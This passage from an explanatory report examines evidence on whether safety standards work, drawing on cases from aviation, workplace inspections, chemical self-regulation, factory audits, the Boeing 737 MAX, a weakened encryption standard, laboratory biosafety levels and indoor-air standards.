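The objectives include tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, and at the higher levels somebody other than the author has to check much of the work. Level A also requires unusually thorough testing. For example, a program might let the engines' thrust reversers open only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. One test with both conditions true would run that line of code, but Level A requires two more, one with the wheels off the ground and one with the lever untouched, to show that each condition can block the reversers on its own.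 A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination. Meeting the objectives shows that the developer took great care, but it doesn't prove that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers infer that from experience.

The FAA checks the evidence before certifying an aircraft, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees, which drew heavy criticism after the two 737 MAX crashes. Once an aircraft is in service, accident investigations and incident reports provide further checks. In December 1974, a TWA flight descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. They told their company, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential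 reporting system for the whole industry. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, so pilots have a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

Barnett and Reig Torra calculated that the risk of death had fallen to about 1 in 13.7 million per boarding by 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. The billion-hour target cannot explain most of this improvement, because the regulators estimated that aircraft systems had caused only a tenth of serious accidents. Better engines, weather forecasts, crew training and air traffic control must have accounted for much of it, along with devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Some of these came with their own standards, including rules that made the warning devices compulsory. The target did keep system failures rare as aircraft came to depend on computers, a change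 that could easily have made flying more dangerous.

### What a lottery can show about inspections

A drop in accidents after an inspection is weak evidence that the inspection caused it. Inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that were not chosen.

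The matched companies were in the same industry and region and, where possible, of similar size. The researchers measured injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' own logs. Inspectors often tell companies to keep better records, which can raise the number of injuries in the logs even when the workplace has become safer. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent compared with the other group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent (8 to 51 per cent). The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales. Levine (2012) told Congress a month later that the benefit lasted at least five years, the longest period they had studied.

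Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but a US Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence as only "moderate". The inspection agency had picked companies at random, but the researchers did not have its list. They had to build their own comparison group, which might have included companies that the agency had picked but not visited.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces for inspection by lottery, and they could identify both those chosen and those not chosen. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being chosen cut injuries that kept people off work by 3 per cent over about four years. The estimate was 4 per cent for workplaces that inspectors actually visited. Chance alone would produce a difference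 this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the foundation, which paid for the study, called the result "highly suggestive" but not yet strong evidence.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that the federal inspections reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. Part of the gap may arise because some workplaces that lost the lottery in one year were inspected soon afterwards, so a simple comparison understates the benefit. The paper also estimates that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces more carefully.

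A reduction of 3 to 10 per cent is small compared with the improvement in boiler or airliner safety, but it is the effect of a single inspection. It excludes hazards that companies fix because they fear an inspection, and improvements they would make without one. The studies measure the effect of inspections once rules exist. They provide only indirect evidence that the rules themselves are good, since enforcing useless rules would probably not have prevented injuries.

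Figures for voluntary schemes need even more care. Levine gave Congress the example of a safety programme that admits only companies with below-average injury rates. Suppose 100 average companies try the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by luck. Only those can join, so the members will look safer than other companies and seem to have improved.

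In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard for workplace safety. They found that companies which sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. After matching similar workplaces and comparing their trends, they estimated that certification itself cut injuries and illnesses by a further 20 per cent. Companies chose whether to seek certification, so a decision to take safety seriously might explain both the certificate and the improvement. The study is still some evidence that a management-system standard can reduce harm.

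### Conditions for success

Boiler explosions and automatic reactor shutdowns are easy to recognise, so engineers could tell when a precaution had failed, and failures were common enough for them to learn quickly. When 200 boilers explode every year, the effect of a code that halves the danger will be visible within a year or two. Rare catastrophes are different. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 74 per cent chance of getting through thirty years without one. A standard that halves the annual risk raises that chance only to 86 per cent, so thirty years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the standard had worked.

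The nuclear and aviation industries partly solve this problem by learning from smaller failures. That works only when the small failures have the same causes as the large ones. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, company managers were aboard partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that made a worker miss time. They had learned nothing about the pressure in the well from their record on slips and falls. Laboratories can count accidental infections, but they cannot tell from the count whether somebody plans to release a virus on purpose. AI developers can record failed tests and minor incidents, but they do not yet know which of these resemble the start of a catastrophe.

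Inspectors also had access, and companies had reason to listen to them. An owner who turned the boiler inspector away could lose his insurance or permission to operate, and an aircraft manufacturer cannot sell an airliner without FAA certification. Governments could give inspectors similar access to AI companies and DNA manufacturers, with similar penalties for refusing. Finding everyone who needs inspecting would be harder, because a small laboratory can fit in a rented room and is easier to hide than a nuclear plant.

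## Where have safety standards failed?

An industry can adopt a safety standard widely and still see little benefit. Companies may sign up and change nothing, auditors may certify a dangerous factory, regulators may let companies do too much of their own checking, and someone who helps draft the standard may want it to be weak. A bad standard can also do harm through false assurance, when people trust a product or company too much because it is certified.

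### Free riding in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1988 the industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring its members to take part in a programme named Responsible Care.

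Members had to accept ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes did not require specific results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how large the reduction should be, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded itself once a year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it expelled nobody through the 1990s.

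This arrangement invited free riding, because a member could pollute as before and still point to its membership when neighbours or journalists complained. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the programme.

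The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on how large an accidental spill must be before companies have to report it. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant would normally emit each year, given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. If a plant's emissions fall from 130 units to 120 in a year while those of similar plants fall from 100 to 80, the plant has cut its pollution but has gone from 30 units above the norm to 40.

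Members of the programme polluted more than comparable companies at the start and improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members began cutting faster while members continued at about their old pace. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look worse at the start. The study is therefore good evidence that members did not improve faster than other companies, but weaker evidence that the programme made them worse.

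Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, may have worked better against accidents than against pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants between 1988 and 2001, a fall of 69 per cent. Matching similar plants instead gave an estimate of 0.66 prevented accidents. Even the smaller figure is a real benefit. A voluntary code would plausibly do more to prevent explosions, which wreck the company's own plant, than pollution, which mostly harms other people.

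King and Lenox thought the chemical industry's programme needed well-informed outsiders with the power to punish. Nuclear operators already faced such outsiders. Their industry body had twice given its own assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In 1992, campaigners telephoned 192 chemical plants with nine questions about policies that members of the programme were supposed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. Chemical companies began to review one another in 1996, a milder check than the nuclear industry's. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants would or could provide the information.

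In 2002 the association voted to require outside certification from 2005. Debra Phillips, who ran the programme, wrote that some members had feared a "robotic process focused on paperwork rather than ethics". King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had helped bring about the reforms and that they seemed to be working.

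Later studies found no sign that certification itself helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but the certifiers checked management systems, and a company can run an orderly management system without reducing its emissions. Numerical limits on emissions, with a penalty for exceeding them, would have given the certifiers something more useful to check. The association did start to require members to publish their performance data, which at least lets outsiders compare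 them.

### A certificate in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, that made jeans mainly for the German discount chain KiK. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. *Karachi Nightmare* (Sutherland, 2012) gives 258 as the most frequently cited death toll and reports that the US fire-protection association had never recorded a deadlier factory fire.

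Clean Clothes Campaign, which campaigned for the victims, summarises the official findings in its *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. The factory had no fire alarms. Its owners had illegally added a wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Grids covered the windows, and both exits on the second floor were permanently locked.

Social Accountability International, a nonprofit in New York, owned the SA8000 standard but did not inspect factories. A related body accredited certifiers, including an Italian company called RINA. RINA certified the factory without visiting it. It had hired a local firm, RI&CA, to do the audit, and that firm had no accreditation.

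The audit was easy to prepare for. Two inspectors spent four days at the factory, and its managers knew they were coming, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*, which reprinted a *New York Times* investigation. Survivors said that managers had told them to lie about conditions or lose their jobs. A programme to promote the clothing industry also paid 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards an inspection, but only if the factory passed, according to Pakistan Today's *Safety Last*.

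RINA (2018) maintained that the factory met the standard during the audit and that conditions changed in the following two months. Managers could have opened the exits for the inspectors and locked them again afterwards, but they seem less likely to have removed a working alarm system. Even if RINA is right, a safety certificate gives little assurance if a factory can become deadly within weeks.

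The certificate also reassured the buyer, KiK. Its *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says that outside auditors examined the factory four times, until they had no fire safety findings left, and that the company placed its orders in good faith. Without a certificate, the buyer might have asked more questions.

Surprise visits, interviews with workers away from the factory, and auditors whose pay did not depend on the result would all have made the deception harder. Social Accountability International banned subcontracted audits in Pakistan in December 2012, and RINA says that the SA8000 system later strengthened its fire safety requirements. The garment industry made a larger change in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Clothing brands and trade unions signed a binding contract called the Accord. Under it, independent engineers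 inspect factories and publish their findings, and brands must stop buying from factories that refuse to make repairs. The Accord expanded to Pakistan only in 2023, more than ten years after the Karachi fire.

### Boeing and the FAA

Private auditors have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Government regulators don't have this incentive, but they can come to depend on a company's engineers. Before 2009, the FAA appointed the Boeing employees who did certification work on its behalf and dealt with them directly. From 2009, Boeing selected and supervised them.

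Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", so the ban on designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic did not apply.

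The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew of the test, but a House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In 2016 Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch, from 0.6 degrees at a time to 2.5, and important FAA officials did not know about the change.

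By then, the FAA was also doing less of the checking itself. It had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of respondents who did this work said they felt undue pressure. Delegation did not cause every mistake. After the first crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

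An independent review of the assumption about pilots would probably have exposed the danger. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to validate a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating the related safety findings, and to approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing also redesigned MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. But the FAA still delegates, partly because doing all the work itself would be expensive. In 2019 its acting head told senators that this would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

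### A weak standard by design

Encryption software needs random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can read the messages. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, had promoted one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG. It was much slower than the others.

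In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers in a NIST standard, could contain a hidden weakness known only to its designers. NIST continued to recommend it for six more years. In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the method and withdrew it in 2014. Cryptographers widely believe the weakness was deliberate. The NSA has never confirmed this, though one of its senior officials later called its failure to drop support for the method "regrettable".

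The case is an extreme example of capture, in which an interested party shapes a rule to serve its own ends. The interested party was a government agency that supplied much of the expertise, and people who followed the standard had no practical way to know whether the method was secure. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. Capture usually happens more openly, as when companies lobby for lenient wording, which critics say they did with European AI standards.

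NIST had already used a better process for an encryption standard it published in 2001, when it invited proposals from anyone and let cryptographers around the world spend years trying to break them. An open contest for the random-number generator would probably have eliminated Dual_EC_DRBG, which had few merits. After the scandal, outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers of its own and to feel free to reject the advice of the NSA, which the law still requires it to consult. In 2016 NIST adopted new rules for openness and began a public contest for encryption that could resist quantum computers. The contest produced its first standards in 2024.

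### Is poor enforcement to blame?

Defenders of standards can reply that most of these are failures of enforcement, an argument that fits Ali Enterprises best. If the factory had followed SA8000, its exits would have been open and far fewer people would have died. RINA says that its assessment was no substitute for enforcing Pakistan's safety laws, and an electrical inspector told the official inquiry that his department had stopped inspecting factories in 2003. But the SA8000 system's own audit rules allowed the factory to prepare for the auditors.

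Weak oversight and the safety standard itself both contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing withheld information that a stricter regulator might have uncovered, but the accepted method of assessing risk also let Boeing decide how much protection the aircraft needed based on an optimistic guess about how pilots would respond. An inspector who checked only that Boeing had done the calculation correctly would have missed the problem. Similarly, credit-rating agencies followed their usual procedures before 2008 but gave top grades to mortgage securities because their models badly underestimated how many borrowers could default at once.

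The reply does not work for the other two cases. Strictly enforcing Responsible Care's original codes would have improved paperwork but not necessarily reduced pollution, because the codes set no limits on it. Strictly enforcing Dual_EC_DRBG would have spread its weakness to more computers.

Even when a standard fails only because it is poorly enforced, people deciding whether to promote it should judge it by the enforcement it is likely to get. Suppose an industry would have 100 accidents a year with no checks, and customers' own checks prevent 25 of them, leaving 75. A new standard would prevent 40 if every company followed it, but only half do, so it prevents 20. If customers trust companies' certificates and stop checking, the industry will have 80 accidents a year, five more than before the standard.

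## What do standards for laboratories and indoor air require?

A pathogen from a laboratory can start a pandemic only if it escapes and then spreads from person to person. Laboratory standards are meant to prevent the escape, and newer standards for indoor air are meant to slow the spread. The air standards would work just as well against a pathogen that came from an animal or a terrorist. Laboratories have followed written safety rules for fifty years, but the main American standard for infectious particles in indoor air dates only from 2023.

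### From Asilomar to ISO 35001

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and give people cancer. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume them. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. These included physical precautions, such as ventilated cabinets, and biological ones, such as putting the foreign genes into weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

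The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into the NIH Guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and called for a committee at each research institution to review experiments. At least two members of each committee must now come from outside the institution. NIH relaxed many of the original rules within a few years, as experience suggested most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. Cihon knew of no precedent for standards that govern fundamental research. The NIH Guidelines come close, although a government funder wrote them rather than a standards body.

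The guidelines cover only recombinant and synthetic genetic material. A laboratory that grows unmodified tuberculosis bacteria needs other advice. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH have given it since 1984 in the manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL). The World Health Organization (WHO) has published its own manual since 1983.

Both manuals concentrated on equipment and working practices. In 2008, 76 participants from 24 countries wrote CWA 15793, which described how a laboratory should manage its biological risks. They wrote it as a workshop agreement, a quick type of agreement offered by CEN, the European standards body. A workshop agreement needs only the participants' consent and normally expires within six years. CWA 15793 lapsed in 2014, and ISO published a full international standard on the same subject, ISO 35001, in 2019.

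### The four biosafety levels

The BMBL sorts laboratories into four biosafety levels (BSL). Each level keeps the precautions of the level below and adds more:

| Level | Suitable for | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, regular disinfection, no eating, no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Restricted access, training on the particular pathogen, a ventilated cabinet for work that could splash or make a mist |
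| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | A cabinet for all open work with the pathogen, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward and does not return to the rest of the building |
| BSL-4 | Ebola and Nipah viruses | Sealed glove boxes or full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on the way out, treatment of all liquid waste, an isolated building or zone |

BSL-3 is stricter than BSL-2 largely because of the danger of breathing in the pathogen. Gloves and care with needles prevent most hepatitis B infections because the virus spreads through blood, but tuberculosis bacteria can float across a room, so the room itself has to contain them. At BSL-4, exhaust air typically passes through two high-efficiency filters in a row. Each stops at least 99.97 per cent of particles 0.3 micrometres across, so if both work, at most about one in 11 million gets through.

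In 2020, the fourth edition of WHO's laboratory biosafety manual moved away from fixed biosafety levels. It recommends a core set of precautions for every laboratory, with additions that depend on a local risk assessment. The danger depends on the task as well as the pathogen, since testing a patient's swab for a virus is much safer than growing litres of it. A country that ties each pathogen to a level may also build expensive laboratories that it cannot afford to maintain. The new approach is more flexible, but it gives inspectors less to check and relies more on the judgement of the people doing the work.

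### Containment and management

Biosafety levels are mostly prescriptive. An inspector at a BSL-3 laboratory can count the doors and hold a smoke tube near the gap under one to check that air flows inward. ISO 35001 is a management-system standard and doesn't specify such features. A laboratory meets it through its procedures, from assessing hazards to investigating accidents. These procedures have to cover theft and misuse, which the Asilomar meeting ignored.

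An accident at the CDC in June 2014 shows why a laboratory needs good management as well as good equipment. Staff in a BSL-3 laboratory treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals to kill them, then sent the samples to laboratories with fewer precautions. Some of the bacteria may have survived, so dozens of workers had to take antibiotics, though nobody fell ill. The building had worked as intended, and the CDC's investigation blamed the lack of a written plan, approved by senior staff, for making sure the method killed the bacteria. ISO 35001 covers this kind of procedure.

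Physical containment and management can also fail together. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among livestock near Pirbright, England. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains at a site licensed for dangerous animal viruses. A government laboratory and a vaccine company shared the drains and had not settled who should pay to replace them. Checking the drains against a rule would have revealed the problem, but someone also had to be responsible for fixing it.

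These documents also differ in who can enforce them:

| Document | Who writes it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | NIH | NIH, by suspending or ending funding |
| BMBL | CDC and NIH | Nobody directly, though regulators and funders use it as a benchmark |
| WHO manual | WHO, with outside experts | National governments that adopt it |
| ISO 35001 | An ISO committee of national standards bodies | Any government, funder or customer that demands it |

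US law is stricter for about sixty especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. Laboratories that hold them must register with the government, put staff through background checks and accept inspections. Federal regulations also direct these laboratories to consider the BMBL when they write their safety plans. But a private American laboratory that has no federal funding and holds no select agents can largely ignore both the BMBL and the NIH Guidelines. No biosafety inspector had been looking for the unlicensed laboratory that a city code officer found in Reedley, California, in December 2022. She noticed a garden hose coming through the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse and found about a thousand mice and many vials inside, some with labels naming diseases such as malaria and HIV.

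### The 2025 executive order and its follow-up

Biosafety levels specify how to contain an experiment, but not whether anyone should do it. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They worked in BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions. Critics argued that the knowledge was not worth even a small chance of a pandemic. Work that makes a pathogen more dangerous in ways like this is often called gain-of-function research.

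On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It directed officials to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and replace the government's 2024 oversight policy within 120 days, and it called for new rules on screening DNA orders. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May, and universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement policy was more than ten months late.

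The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could do serious harm to society and that either seeks any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. A new independent body must review any experiment that might produce such an outcome before an agency can fund it. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals involve banned research or research that needs review, and the review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements that a proposal involves neither. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. False statements may also lead to penalties under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover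 triple damages.

The policy does not mention the NIH Guidelines or the BMBL, and it leaves the select-agent regulations in place, so the existing safety rules still govern the research it permits. Its most direct effect on laboratory standards may be abroad. Before an agency funds potentially dangerous research in another country, it must ensure that the foreign institution meets US standards for biosafety and biosecurity oversight. The policy lets agencies judge foreign oversight with their own "risk-based method" instead of ISO 35001, which could have provided a common test for laboratories everywhere.

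Earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one considers what an experiment could lead to, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the change because no list can cover everything that researchers might do. He writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such research. But the new policy is vague about risk. It counts research as having dangerous potential if experts would expect a listed outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and it does not give a number for that likelihood. Two university committees could reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment, and with a five-year ban at stake, a cautious one might block useful work. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), in Infection Control Today,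 reports a warning from infectious disease experts that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

According to the same article, the policy takes effect in mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review system. Institutions that take federal money must also report dangerous research that other funders pay for. The U.S. Government only encourages institutions without federal money to follow equivalent procedures, and acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

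### How little the accident record shows

Nobody knows how much safer these standards have made laboratories. Surveys and published reports recorded about 4,000 laboratory infections worldwide between 1930 and 1978, while published reports for 2000 to 2021 describe a little over 300. Safer practices probably account for some of the difference, but vaccines and antibiotics also improved, and the later figure leaves out unpublished cases, some of which the earlier surveys counted. Nobody has reliable figures for how many people worked with each pathogen, so it is impossible to calculate an infection rate.

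The United States has no single system that requires every laboratory to report accidents. Select-agent laboratories report their accidents to the government, and institutions under the NIH Guidelines report significant accidents involving engineered material. Canada has required all laboratories with a pathogen licence to report exposures since 2015 and publishes the totals, usually several dozen incidents a year. A national record like this could eventually show whether a change in the rules has helped.

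As with companies' injury logs, better reporting can hide an improvement in safety. Suppose ISO 35001 cuts a country's laboratory infections from ten a year to five, but also leads staff to report every case instead of half of them. The authorities will hear of about five cases a year before and after the change.

Common infections are also a poor guide to the accident that longtermists fear most, the escape of a pathogen that can spread around the world. The most likely case so far is the H1N1 influenza that appeared in 1977. It was nearly identical to strains from the early 1950s, which suggests that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. One uncertain case in fifty years is too little evidence to tell whether any standard has changed the risk.

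### Clean air for each person

If a dangerous pathogen escapes, the air in schools and offices affects how fast it spreads. At the White House's request, ASHRAE, the engineering society that writes American ventilation standards, agreed in December 2022 to develop one for infectious aerosols, the tiny airborne particles that carry pathogens. The committee first met on 28 February 2023, and ASHRAE approved Standard 241 116 days later, according to the Environmental Law Institute. Cihon had described four years as the usual upper limit for writing a standard, so a standards body can work much faster when the need is urgent and a government is pushing for a result.

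Standard 241 sets a minimum flow of clean air for each person in a room. Outdoor air counts as clean, and so does indoor air after a filter has removed the infectious particles or ultraviolet light has inactivated them. The total from these sources is called the equivalent clean airflow. For a classroom the target is 20 litres a second per person, so a class of 25 needs 500 litres a second. The ventilation system might bring in 125 litres a second from outdoors. If it also recirculates 300 litres a second through a filter that removes 75 per cent of the infectious particles, that counts as another 225. A portable air cleaner could supply the remaining 150.

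ASHRAE Standard 241 is a performance standard, so the owner can choose the cheapest mix of fans, filters and lamps that meets it. Offices need 15 litres of clean air a second per person and gyms need 40, since people exercising breathe harder and exhale more particles. Sherman explains in *Overview of ASHRAE Standard 241* that the rates are intended to make the risk equal everywhere. They cover only particles that travel across a room, so they do little to protect somebody face to face with an infectious person.

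Buildings have to supply this much air only in an "infection risk management mode", and ASHRAE lets the responsible authorities determine when buildings must use it. Until then, owners prepare a plan and check that their equipment works. The rushed drafting left at least one practical problem. *Bridging the Gaps* (English and Zaatari, 2025) points out that the standard's 25 types of space do not match the categories in the ventilation standards that buildings must also meet, so designers have to decide which categories correspond.

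### How much cleaner air reduces infection

Engineers often estimate airborne risk with the Wells-Riley formula, which Riley and colleagues published in 1978, building on earlier work by William Wells:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*Iqpt*/*Q*)

- *P* is the probability that a susceptible person in the room becomes infected.
- *I* is the number of infectious people.
- *q* is the rate at which each of them gives off infectious doses, in quanta an hour.
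- *p* is the volume of air that each person breathes, in cubic metres an hour.
- *t* is the time spent in the room, in hours.
- *Q* is the total flow of clean air, in cubic metres an hour.

A quantum is the dose that would infect 63 per cent of people who each inhaled it. Infectious people add *Iq* quanta to the air every hour, and clean air dilutes these quanta, so each cubic metre contains *Iq*/*Q* quanta. Somebody who breathes *p* cubic metres an hour for *t* hours inhales *Iqpt*/*Q* quanta. The exponential term is the chance of escaping infection at that dose.

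In a hypothetical classroom of 25 people, one person is infectious and gives off 50 quanta an hour (an invented figure). Everyone breathes 0.5 cubic metres of air an hour and stays for 5 hours, so *Iqpt* is 1 × 50 × 0.5 × 5, or 125. With 5 litres a second of clean air per person, *Q* is 125 litres a second, or 450 cubic metres an hour. Each susceptible person inhales 125 ÷ 450, or 0.28 quanta, and has about a 24 per cent chance of infection. At 20 litres a second per person, *Q* rises to 1,800 cubic metres an hour, the dose falls to 0.07 quanta, and the risk falls to about 7 per cent. If the other 24 people are all susceptible, the expected number of new infections falls from nearly six to fewer than two.

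Clean air helps less when a pathogen is extremely contagious. If an infected person gives off 500 quanta an hour, the same improvement in airflow would cut the risk of infection only from 94 to 50 per cent. Riley and colleagues estimated that one child in a measles outbreak at a New York school gave off more than 5,000 quanta an hour.

The formula assumes that air mixes instantly and evenly, that the concentration of quanta stays constant, and that everyone is equally susceptible. In a real room, someone at a desk next to an infectious person usually faces a higher risk than someone by the window. *q* is also very uncertain, because researchers often estimate it from the number of people who fell ill in an outbreak, and some infectious people give off far more quanta than others. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two levels of airflow than for predicting the number of infections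 in a particular classroom.

Evidence from real buildings is mixed. Italian researchers compared more than 10,000 classrooms in the Marche region during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that the risk of infection was at least 74 per cent lower in the 316 with mechanical ventilation, though those schools may have differed in other ways. In a small randomised trial in Australian care homes, air purifiers in residents' bedrooms did not significantly reduce respiratory infections, perhaps because residents were also infected in shared rooms.

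### Building codes and adoption

Standard 241 is voluntary until a legal jurisdiction makes it mandatory, the same status that ASHRAE (2023) describes in a notice in its green building standard. State and local governments in the United States usually adopt a model building code, which cites many private standards, and local officials then refuse permits to buildings that do not comply. ASHRAE wrote Standard 241 in language that officials could enforce if a code cited it. But most code requirements apply only to new buildings and major renovations. If builders replace or renovate 2 per cent of a city's floor space every year, a new requirement will reach less than a fifth of it within ten years. Reaching the rest sooner would take a separate law or a great deal of money.

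Adoption has been slow. The standard appears to be voluntary throughout the United States. Marwa Zaatari, a member of its committee, says in ACHR News' *How ASHRAE Standard 241 Controls Infectious Aerosols* that it is not a required building code. A few buildings have met it, including a Boston primary school described in ACHR News' *Boston's Otis Elementary Now Meets ASHRAE 241 Benchmark* (2026). In that article, Peter Cantone of the company Smart Air Defense says school leaders are often afraid to test their air because they could be blamed for a bad result if they have no money for repairs.

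States have done more about indoor air in general. Thirteen passed laws on it between 2020 and 2025, mostly for schools, according to the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Toward Cleaner Air*. California's 2022 law requires schools to install better filters and monitor carbon dioxide where feasible, according to the center's *Toward Cleaner Indoor Air*. People exhale carbon dioxide, so a high reading suggests that a room needs more outdoor air.

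In February 2026, two U.S. representatives reintroduced a bill that would pay part of the cost through tax credits. Cleanfax's *Bipartisan Airborne Act Reintroduced* gives the basic rates as $5 a square foot for better filters and $50 for new heating and ventilation systems, up to half the cost of the project. Owners could qualify by meeting either Standard 241 or ASHRAE's ordinary ventilation standard, 62.1. Many would probably choose 62.1 because it requires much less clean air.

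### Why some longtermists favour air standards

Cleaner air works against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified, because a filter removes particles whatever virus they carry. Vaccines take months to develop even after scientists identify the pathogen, and checks on DNA orders can miss sequences not yet recognised as dangerous. Cleaner air also protects people who refuse vaccines or masks, and it does not depend on finding every dangerous laboratory.

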